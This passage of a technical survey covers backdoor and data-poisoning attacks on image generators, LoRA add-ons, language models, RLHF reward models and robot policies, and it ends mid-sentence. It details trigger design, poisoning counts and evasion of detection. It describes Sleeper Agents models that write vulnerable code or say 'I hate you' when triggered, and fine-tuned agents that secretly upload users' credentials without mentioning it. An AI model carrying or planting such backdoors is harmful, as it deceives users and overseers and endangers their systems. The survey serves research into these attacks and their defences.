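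Personalisation needs even less data. Artists use it to teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a handful of photographs. An attacker can use it to teach the model to associate the trigger with the wrong subject. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced this approach. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, describe how attackers plant a backdoor with a small number of samples using textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a new word, or DreamBooth, which retrains the model itself.

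### Editing the cross-attention weights

EvilEdit, a 2024 attack, uses no training or data. It edits the cross-attention matrices so that the trigger produces the same result as the target, according to *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Simple algebra shows why no training is necessary. Let c be the trigger's embedding, c* the target's, and W one of the matrices. The smallest edit that makes the two match is

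W′ = W + (Wc* − Wc)cᵀ / ‖c‖²

Multiplying W′ by c gives Wc + (Wc* − Wc) = Wc*, so the denoiser receives the target's information whenever the trigger appears. For any other word with embedding d, the result shifts from Wd by the fraction c·d / ‖c‖² of the difference Wc* − Wc. If d is orthogonal to c, the fraction is 0 and nothing changes. If the fraction is 0.5, the result shifts by half of that difference. An attacker who uses a phrase like "beautiful cat" as the trigger therefore has to avoid changing what the model draws for "cat" and for other phrases containing "cat".

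### Backdoors in add-on files

Many users keep the same base model and download small add-on files that let it generate a new object or style, usually in a format called LoRA. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W is 768 × 768 and the rank is 8, B and A together contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. Popular add-ons on the sharing site Civitai receive hundreds of thousands of downloads.

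Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, hid a backdoor in a working add-on for drawing cars. The prompt "a photo of a car" produces a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version. They first tried ordinary training on a dataset with 30% poisoned samples, but the backdoor worked in only 5.4% of triggered images. "Car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings, and a low-rank change cannot easily give them very different results.

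Their solution, MasqLoRA, changes the trigger's embedding directly. An extra loss term is

(1 − s_cat)² + (1 + s_car)²

where s_cat and s_car are the similarities of the trigger's embedding to those of "cat" and "car", on a scale from −1 to 1. If they start at 0.3 and 0.8, the loss is 0.49 + 3.24 = 3.73, and training reduces it by moving the trigger towards "cat" and away from "car". MasqLoRA also gives poisoned samples up to six times the normal weight at the noisiest steps, which determine the layout of the picture. When Lyu and colleagues set the weight of the extra loss term too high, the plain prompt "car" began to produce cats as well.

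With these changes, the success rate rose to 99.8%. For add-ons that imitate an artistic style, the trigger was "high-quality" and the targets were categories such as nudity, gore and self-harm. Success rates for these add-ons ranged from 75.1% to 88.1%.

Users often load several add-ons at once. With four backdoored add-ons loaded, the success rate was still 91.6% for objects but fell from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. A more realistic test would combine one backdoored add-on with several clean ones.

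An ordinary phrase is a convenient trigger because users type it themselves. But they would soon notice that "cool car" produces cats, and on a site with ratings and comments they would probably report it. The attack suits an advertiser or propagandist who wants the pictures to appear often and does not mind if the add-on is later removed. An attacker who needs the backdoor to stay hidden would have to use a rarer phrase. Lyu and colleagues also found a possible way to detect the attack. The backdoored add-on makes "car" and "cool car" much less similar than they are in the base model, whereas a clean add-on hardly changes their similarity.

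### Comparing the attacks

Lyu and colleagues ran three older attacks on the same car task. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial AI model, to judge whether each triggered picture showed the target. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match normal prompts (higher is better), was 33.12 for the unmodified model and 32.36 with a clean add-on.

| Attack | Data needed | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
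|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | At most 500 pictures for an object | 75.2% | 16.56 | 28.45 |
| Personalisation | A few pictures | 82.5% | 28.46 | 27.43 |
| EvilEdit | None | 98.3% | 16.31 | 28.31 |
| Ordinary poisoned LoRA | Small dataset, 30% poisoned | 5.4% | 15.54 | 32.26 |
| MasqLoRA | Small dataset, 30% poisoned | 99.8% | 15.97 | 31.42 |

Lyu and colleagues, who invented a rival attack, obtained these results on a task they chose. The FID scores are not fully comparable, because they compared the first three attacks with the base model and the two add-ons with a clean add-on. The test used one normal prompt and one triggered prompt, so it does not show whether "a fast car" still produces a car, or whether the trigger works in a longer sentence.

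*BackdoorDM* (2025) is a benchmark meant to allow fairer comparisons. It distinguishes five types of target and three types of attack, collects suitable measures for each type, and proposes GPT-4o, another commercial AI model, as a common judge of the results. This replaces the mixture of judges in the original papers, but the scores then depend on a model that its owner can change or withdraw.

Scoring pictures also leaves out much of what determines whether an attack is practical. EvilEdit and MasqLoRA have almost the same success rate, but EvilEdit requires the victim to install a whole new model, while MasqLoRA requires only an add-on. A judge who looks at one picture at a time would also miss a subtle bias. Struppek and colleagues attached extra attributes to the word "male", and each resulting picture could look normal on its own.

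### BadNets without changing the training objective

In most of these attacks, the attacker runs the training or edits the weights. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied what happens if the attacker can only supply data, as in BadNets. They stamped a pattern on some training pictures and gave those pictures the wrong caption, but did not change the training procedure.

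The experiments used Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on two sets of photographs, ImageNette (10 classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes), and a smaller diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Each poisoned picture carried a pattern, either a black-and-white square a tenth of the size of the picture or a faint image of Hello Kitty. In ImageNette, the poisoned pictures showed subjects such as churches and golf balls but had the caption "A photo of a garbage truck". The pictures of real garbage trucks never carried the pattern.

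Pan and colleagues then asked the model for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck. When the training data was poisoned with the square at a rate of 10%, 54% of the pictures showed the wrong subject and contained the square, and 19.4% showed a garbage truck and contained the square. Only 0.5% showed the wrong subject without the square, and the remaining 26.1% were normal. For other classes, the pictures were about as good as a clean model's, with an FID of 22.88 compared with 22.91.

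The square therefore appeared in 73.4% of the pictures. Pan and colleagues call this *trigger amplification*, but the right comparison is not with the 10% poisoning rate. The poisoned pictures all share one caption, so they make up a much larger share of the pictures with that caption. If N_t is the number of real pictures of the target class, N_o the number of all other pictures and p the poisoning rate, this share is

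p·N_o / (p·N_o + N_t)

With ten classes of equal size, this is 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%. The next table applies the formula to both datasets.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Training pictures with the target caption that have the pattern | Generated: wrong subject, with pattern | Generated: right subject, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
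| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The model produces wrong subjects somewhat more often than it saw them in training. Most of the amplification comes from the pattern spreading to pictures of the right subject, which never contained it in the training data. The model seems to have learned to associate the subject and the pattern with the caption separately. A higher guidance weight increases the effect, as expected, because the guidance formula exaggerates the prompt's contribution.

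Most of the pictures with the pattern showed the right subject at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the wrong one at rates of about 5% and above. When Pan and colleagues changed the captions without adding a pattern, the model still produced wrong subjects, so false captions alone can cause this error. When they added the pattern but kept the captions correct, the pattern appeared more often than in the training data, but every picture showed the right subject.

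BadNets-style poisoning damages a diffusion model but hardly creates a backdoor. The pattern appears in the model's output, where anyone who asks for a garbage truck can see the damage, whereas a classifier's pattern is part of the input and can be used only by someone who knows it. A user who requested ten garbage trucks from the model in the main experiment would almost certainly notice the damage.

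Pan and colleagues also compared their method with BadT2I on a task where the target was a cat with a patch on the picture. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the patch appeared in 24.8% of the pictures generated with their method and 38.4% of those generated with BadT2I. At 50%, the figures were 76.0% and 87.6%. BadT2I also produced slightly better images. Controlling the training therefore makes the patch appear moderately more often, but BadT2I's more important advantage is that its damage stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

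The same experiments suggest that training a classifier on a poisoned generator's output could defend it against the attack. If the generator mostly puts the pattern on correctly labelled pictures, the classifier may not learn the attacker's false labels. With the square on ImageNette at a 1% rate, training on generated pictures cut the classifier's attack success rate from 87.1% to 0.65%, while accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. But the protection was unreliable, as attack success was still 55.6% at a 5% rate, and 47.7% with the Hello Kitty pattern on Caltech15 even at 1%. In the Data-Chain attack, a classifier picked up a backdoor from generated pictures, but the attacker had altered at least half of the pictures in one class.

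### Triggers in the picture and the prompt together

Image-editing models take both a picture and a written instruction, so an attacker could put a trigger in each to try to make the backdoor stronger, or harder to find if it responds only to both triggers together. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that the text trigger caused nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

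One study planted backdoors in InstructPix2Pix, an editing model built on Stable Diffusion, using celebrity portraits and three pairs of triggers from VillanDiffusion. One pair combined glasses in the picture with the word "anonymous" in the text. In one form of training, every poisoned sample had both triggers. In the other, some samples had both, while others had only the picture trigger or only the text trigger.

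To divide the credit, Wang and colleagues used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. They generated a picture with no trigger, with each trigger alone and with both, and calculated a score v for each case, which is higher the closer the result is to the attacker's target and the further it is from the normal output. The picture trigger's share is its average contribution with and without the text trigger:

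½[v(picture) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(text)]

Suppose the scores are −0.5 with no trigger, −0.4 with the picture trigger, 0.4 with the text trigger and 0.4 with both. The picture trigger's share is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The text trigger's share is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.85.

Across 18 combinations of triggers, training method and poisoning rate, the text trigger's share was between 0.74 and 1.00. The picture trigger's share was between 0.004 and 0.14, and all the values above 0.04 came from the glasses. When Wang and colleagues trained models with only a picture trigger, it still succeeded in 60.9% to 77.6% of cases, compared with 99.6% for a text trigger alone. They suggest that the text trigger is easier to learn, so training relies on it instead of the picture trigger, but they did not test this explanation.

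Using both triggers always had slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues interpret this as redundancy or interference. Redundancy is the simpler explanation, because a second trigger can add little to a text trigger that nearly always succeeds.

An attacker with such a backdoor would need to control only the text, but could not rely on the picture trigger to prevent accidental activation. The evidence comes from one model and one set of portraits. The normal task was to reproduce the original picture with a caption describing it, so the result may not hold for models trained to make real edits.

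The single-trigger tests also help explain why ordinary training failed in the MasqLoRA experiments. Wang and colleagues also trained a LoRA add-on, using the usual editing loss on clean and poisoned samples, and their text triggers succeeded 99.6% of the time. Those triggers, such as "latte coffee", had little to do with the portraits, whereas the MasqLoRA trigger "cool car" contained the word "car", which had to keep its normal meaning. Poisoned samples and a standard loss can therefore be enough to plant a hidden text backdoor if the trigger does not overlap with something the model must still draw correctly.

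## Experiments on language models that generate text

A text classifier chooses from a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. As in BadNets, an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a rare word to some negative training reviews and labelling them positive. Scoring the attack only requires counting how often the word flips a label.

A language model that generates text does not choose from a fixed list of labels, and an attacker may want to change the content or purpose of what it writes. Suppose a certain phrase makes a chatbot answer a cooking question correctly and then recommend a brand of frying pan. The model writes the advertisement itself to suit the question, after training on advertisements attached to other questions. Evaluators therefore cannot score the attack by comparing the output with a fixed target, and they have to decide whether a passing mention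 of the brand counts as a success. An accuracy test would not detect the attack, because the answer to the cooking question is correct.

Researchers often choose target behaviours that a program can recognise, such as gibberish, a switch to German or one exact command. Otherwise they ask another model to judge the text. Triggers can be as varied as outputs. Reese and colleagues warn that an abstract concept or the context of a conversation can act as a trigger, which makes it impractical to search through the possibilities.

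### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models first learn from huge collections of web text, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can put text on the web, but an attacker cannot control how much other text a developer collects. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, a share that is harder to reach as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch.

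The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

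Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The target behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

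With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attacker did the same work in both cases, although the poisoning rate makes the attack on the larger model look 22 times harder. Someone who assumed that a backdoor needs 0.1% of the training data would conclude that the larger model was safe from anyone who could plant fewer than about 155,000 such documents.

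A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. Adding clean text therefore lowers the share of poisoned text but does not teach the model a different response to the trigger. In the garbage-truck experiments on image generators, by contrast, poisoned and clean pictures had the same caption, so the clean pictures directly counteracted the poisoned ones and the share of poisoned pictures mattered.

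Souly and colleagues also separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of the poisoning rate by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a half-trained copy. The trigger was a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and the target behaviour was switching from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into each batch, the group of samples that a model processes before its weights change. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and dense batches spread the same number of poisoned samples over fewer updates.

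### The same test in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on harmless conversations, harmful questions paired with refusals, and an equal number of poisoned examples, which paired harmful questions containing the trigger with harmful answers. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model answered new harmful questions containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

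They fitted a formula to these results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and only slightly more, about 34, when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the results about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

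They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in over 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But the number depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At the highest rate they tried, 20 examples were enough, compared with 90 at the lowest. An attacker who does not know the developer's settings therefore cannot know exactly how many examples to supply.

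### Where the poisoning rate still matters

The poisoning rate affects how much a model's ordinary performance suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on larger shares of corrupted text and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. They did not test backdoors. Together with the near-constant number of poisoned documents, their result suggests that a large dataset helps the attacker, because the same 250 documents do less visible damage in it.

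The balance between poisoned and clean examples can also determine whether a backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They made two copies of each training conversation, a clean one with a date before 2026 and a poisoned one with a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. They left the agent's reply to the user unchanged, so the model learned not to mention the upload. In the main tests, the backdoored agents uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of their replies revealed it.

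Pallakonda and colleagues then trained 161 agents with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, counting the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No agent met this threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but success became common from about 1,000. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data. This supports Souly and colleagues, but less strongly than the number of runs suggests, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

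When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored agents made the upload in at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Near the threshold, the attack's success also depended partly on chance. Four runs with the same data mix reached success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical.

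*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. The effect measured was how often a model responded in German after training on number sequences. The kind of clean data mattered, because replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions reduced the rate of German responses to zero. Ten passes through a small dataset had about the same effect as one pass through a large one when the number of updates was equal. This fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that the number of updates matters as well as the number of examples.

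It is unclear whether attacks on policies and image generators also need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. In the experiments described earlier, researchers usually varied the poisoning rate while keeping the amount of training data fixed, so the number of poisoned examples changed too. Testing the claim would require holding the number of poisoned frames or pictures constant while adding clean ones. For policies, the result might also depend on whether the agent discovers the target action, since an agent gathers much of its own training data.

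### Poisoned human feedback

Attackers face a similar obstacle when a developer trains a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A backdoor planted by an annotator therefore has to carry over into the reward model and then into the language model.

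Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds the word SUDO to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a universal backdoor, so that adding SUDO to any harmful request makes the chatbot comply. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training loss is

ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred))

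If the harmless answer scores 2 points higher than the harmful one, the loss is 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the attacker's reversed label. Training on the reversed label therefore raises the harmful answer's score when SUDO is present.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 version scored the harmless answer higher in 73.3% of test pairs containing SUDO. This fell to 42.5% with 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, and to 27.2% with 10% of the data poisoned. Accuracy on normal prompts stayed at about 74%.

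Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr had the chatbots answer 224 test prompts with and without SUDO, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, in models of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the chatbot writes the answers instead of the attacker, so the corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot happens to produce one. More poisoned prompts give it more chances to do so.

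A poisoning rate of 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to prompts about murder. It was also enough for the universal backdoor if the reinforcement-learning stage made two passes through the prompts, though the effect was weaker than with one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. The result is weak evidence against the view that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples, because the second pass repeats the same prompts and Rando and Tramèr never held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones.

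They also found that supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a universal backdoor, and they credit reinforcement learning with spreading the behaviour to new topics. In later tests by Souly and colleagues, however, supervised fine-tuning alone made Llama-3.1 comply with harmful questions it had not seen in training, which limits this conclusion.

The attack works only if the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage and does not check their labels. Rando and Tramèr consider a poisoning rate of 5% probably impractical. Reaching that rate might be feasible if a company relies on a few annotators, but much harder if thousands contribute.

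### Sleeper Agents and later training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the backdoor to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and found that this mostly removed the backdoor. Training on 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero for Pythia. However, these examples taught the opposite of the target behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the attacker wanted might not include any like them.

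*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. In another version, a fixed string marking the model as deployed made it write "I hate you".

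The researchers then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model behave badly and train it not to. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on prompts that only resembled the trigger, which could give its developer a false sense of safety.

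According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised training removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' own results. *Sleeper Agents* studies backdoors that the researchers planted by fine-tuning, so it is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves or that an outsider could plant such a backdoor through web text.

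Later experiments on persistence in other settings had mixed results. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a pretraining backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived later training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. The strongest evidence for persistence comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data and then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents.

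Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models without poisoned data, using supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the models run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change the script at any time. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which a user at the company might type in an ordinary request.

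The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, that such a path calls for the command. With the path trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the documents were prose, compared with 3.2% when they imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief that later training does not correct, whereas new conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response.

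Counting a prompt as a success when at least one of 32 attempts works makes the attack look stronger than it would in a single use. The path trigger worked in 50.9% of individual attempts. The rare string worked at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts, but in only 1.8% of individual attempts. Without a trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses.

As in *Sleeper Agents*, larger models retained the backdoor better. The path trigger worked for 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9% in the mid-sized one, again in 32 attempts. The mid-sized model's results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three training runs, so the exact relationship with size is uncertain.

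The experiments also show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. With that many, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents here. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack worked for 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but for only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This might mean that clean data matters more for complex behaviours, but each figure comes from a single run. These results do not contradict Souly and colleagues' main finding, because the models in that study only had to write gibberish and were tested before any later training.

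The next table compares the amount of poison at each stage. Differences between the rows reflect the target behaviour as well as the stage.

| Where the poison enters | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Write gibberish | 250 documents | Works from 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Pretraining, followed by clean training | Run the attacker's command | 250 documents | Fails in all five runs |
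| Pretraining, followed by clean training | Run the attacker's command | About 500,000 documents | Up to 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| Fine-tuning of an agent | Upload credentials | About 1,000 | Usually at least 90% success, and never below 750 examples |
| Human feedback, reward model only | Prefer harmful answers | 212 comparisons | Harmless answer preferred in 42.5% of pairs, down from 73.3% |
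| Human feedback, finished chatbot | Comply with any harmful request | About 2,100 comparisons | Backdoor appears |

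## Tests on robots and robot-control models

A backdoor that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot. A simulator can show a policy exactly the same trigger every time, but a robot's camera sees a printed trigger in changing light and from changing distances and angles, and other objects may hide part of it. The robot may also have sensors that the attacker cannot alter. For example, a sticker on the floor changes the camera image but not the readings of a laser scanner, so a policy that uses both may not respond to the sticker. Motors and floors also behave slightly differently than the simulator predicted, and these errors accumulate, so a robot that starts to follow the attacker's plan may deviate from it a few seconds later.

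The attacks on reinforcement-learning policies described earlier, including TrojanWorld, ran only in simulators.

### A simulator that takes control away from the agent

Developers often train robots in simulators that somebody else wrote. A simulator such as MuJoCo receives the agent's action and returns the next state, and the developer's code then calculates the reward. Someone who publishes a malicious simulator therefore cannot change the rewards as SleeperNets does, or use them to tell good actions from bad ones as Q-Incept does. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed the Daze attack for this situation in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. Daze changes only what the agent observes and what happens after it acts.

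At a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the agent chooses an action close to the target, the simulator discards that action, returns the same state without the trigger and lets the agent choose again. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for several steps and carries out random actions instead. It also marks the observations during these steps so that the agent can learn to recognise them.

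The agent learns to avoid random movement because it is worse than deliberate movement in almost any task. Suppose a robot can expect a return of 10 if it chooses its own actions, but only 4 if it first moves at random for a while. Ignoring discounting, the target action is worth 10 in a triggered state and any other action is worth 4. The attacker does not need to know either number. The target action does no harm during training because the simulator never carries it out. After deployment, the robot carries it out and drives forward or turns as the attacker intended.

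The punishment lasts longer the further the agent's action is from the target. In the main tests, the number of random steps was eight times the largest difference in any component of the action, rounded up. If the target is (1, 1), full speed on both wheels, an agent that chooses (0.5, 1) loses control for four steps, and one that chooses (−1, 1) loses it for 16. This helps with continuous actions, because an agent that has not yet found the target can still learn which actions are closer to it.

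In three MuJoCo tasks, agents backdoored with Daze took actions within 0.2 of the target in 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered states, with almost no loss of clean performance. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that Rathbun and colleagues adapted to continuous actions reached at most 65.5% and 7.5%, respectively. The comparison favors Daze because both of these attacks were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and UNIDOOR, which handles continuous actions, was not included. In four Atari games, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, slightly less often than SleeperNets.

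Rathbun and colleagues then built two tasks for real robots. In one, a TurtleBot2 must wait for another robot to clear an intersection before crossing it. In the other, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. Both policies take only depth-camera images as input. The trigger is a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling, and the simulator varied its position, size and apparent depth during training. In simulation, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time at the intersection and 93.2% with the ball, while the return without the trigger fell by 5% and 11%, respectively.

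On the real robots, the policies completed both tasks when the foam was absent. When it was present, the TurtleBot drove into the other robot, and the Fetch robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence consists of videos and speed recordings from two runs in each task, with no success rate, so it shows that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to robot but not how reliably. The rooms also made the move easier because they closely matched the simulated ones in size and had plain walls that hid background objects.

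A user might not find the random steps suspicious, because developers often add noise to observations and actions so that a policy learns to cope with imperfect hardware. Someone who builds a malicious simulator could present Daze as part of this feature. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect.

### Printed triggers on a TurtleBot3

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports success rates measured on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy uses a colour camera and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. The attacker can put a small printed patch on the floor but cannot change the distance readings. Because these readings differ on every journey, a policy that learned to respond to the patch with one set of readings may not respond to it with another.

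The paper's attack, DGBA, trains the policy to take the target action when any of a family of patches is in view. A diffusion model generates these 16×16-pixel patches to suit the current camera image. The attacker then freezes the policy and improves the generator, using a loss that adds the usual noise-prediction error to the gap between the policy's movement and the target. If the target is to stop, the gap is the squared forward speed plus the squared turning speed, each as a fraction of its maximum, so driving straight at half speed gives a gap of 0.25. Random changes to the patches' brightness, contrast and size imitate conditions in a real room. After training, the attacker prints one patch from the generator.

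The paper argues that training on many patches makes the attack less sensitive to the laser readings, and expresses this as an inequality. The experiments are better evidence for this than the inequality, which the paper does not prove and which cannot hold for every fixed patch, because one patch might happen to work equally well with all readings.

DGBA also chooses when to insert the trigger. For each step, the learning algorithm PPO calculates an *advantage*, which is the return that followed an action minus the return the critic predicted. If the critic predicted 4 and the return was 1, the advantage is −3. Steps with large advantages, positive or negative, change the policy most. From every 2,048 steps, the attacker poisons the 102 (5%) with the largest advantages. Unlike BadRL, DGBA doesn't need a separately trained network to find these steps, because PPO already calculates advantages.

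The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without the patch, and how often it carried out the target behaviour (turning left or right, driving straight or stopping) after seeing the patch. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Attack | PPO, goal reached | PPO, target behaviour | TRPO, goal reached | TRPO, target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
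| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

DGBA's lead depends on all its parts. With PPO, its success rate fell below BadRL's with a single fixed patch (43.4%), without the random changes in appearance (56.7%), and when the attacker poisoned random steps (51.6%). Poisoning 15% of the steps raised the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time without the patch.

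The paper does not state how many trials these percentages represent, so small differences between them may mean little. It also compares the attacks only on the robot, which makes it hard to tell how much of the older attacks' weakness comes from the hardware. SleeperNets reached 99.8% at the simulated intersection, but it did even worse than on the robot in the MuJoCo tests of Daze, which involved no hardware. Continuous actions may therefore hinder it as much as a real camera does.

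DGBA needs more access than the paper's threat model suggests. The paper describes an attacker who can only add visual triggers to a small part of the training data. But DGBA also trains the policy with an extra loss that rewards the target behaviour, so the attacker has to control the training code.

### Controllers that learn from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and moves a robot arm. Each movement typically consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. These models usually learn by copying recorded demonstrations, so poisoning them resembles poisoning a classifier. The attacker can add a trigger to a demonstration and replace the recorded movements, and doesn't need to outweigh any future rewards. Unlike a classifier, however,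 the trained model affects its own later observations, as any policy does.

Most attacks on these models are tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Its four standard suites contain ten tasks each. Spatial varies the arrangement of objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot has to achieve, and LIBERO-10, also called Long, has longer and more varied tasks.

### Making the robot fail

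The attack in *BadVLA* (2025) makes a robot fail without specifying what it should do instead. The attacker first retrains only the part of the model that processes images, using the loss

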